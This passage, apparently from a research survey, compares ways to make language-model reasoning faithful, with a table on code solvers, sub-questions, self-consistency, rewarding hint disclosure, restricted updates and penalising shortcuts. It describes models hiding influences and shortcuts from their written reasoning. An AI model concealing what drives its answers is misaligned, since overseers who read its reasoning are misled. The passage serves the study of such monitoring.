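Hase and Potts also train the text of the reasoning, but their reward favours admitting an influence over hiding it. What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether the reasoning is trained at all. However, their method requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint, and developers seldom have such a check for shortcuts in ordinary work.

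The table sets out which link each approach strengthens.

| Approach | From question to reasoning | From reasoning to answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and a solver | No guarantee | Guaranteed for the code, not the comments | Follows from the design |
| Sub-questions in separate prompts | Less exposed to a user's suggestion | Stronger | Edits and suggested answers, on one model from 2023 |
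| Self-consistency | No clear effect | No clear effect | Mehta's four models, with a score that shouldn't depend on the number of chains |
| Rewarding reasoning that predicts answers | Discloses hints in favour of an option, but few against one | Not a direct target | Hase and Potts, on models of up to 235 billion parameters |
| Restricting the update | Reveals more hints and lookup tables | Stronger | Jia and colleagues, on models of up to 12 billion parameters |
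| Penalising shortcuts in the text | Weaker, with more shortcuts left out | Unknown | Google's accidental training run |
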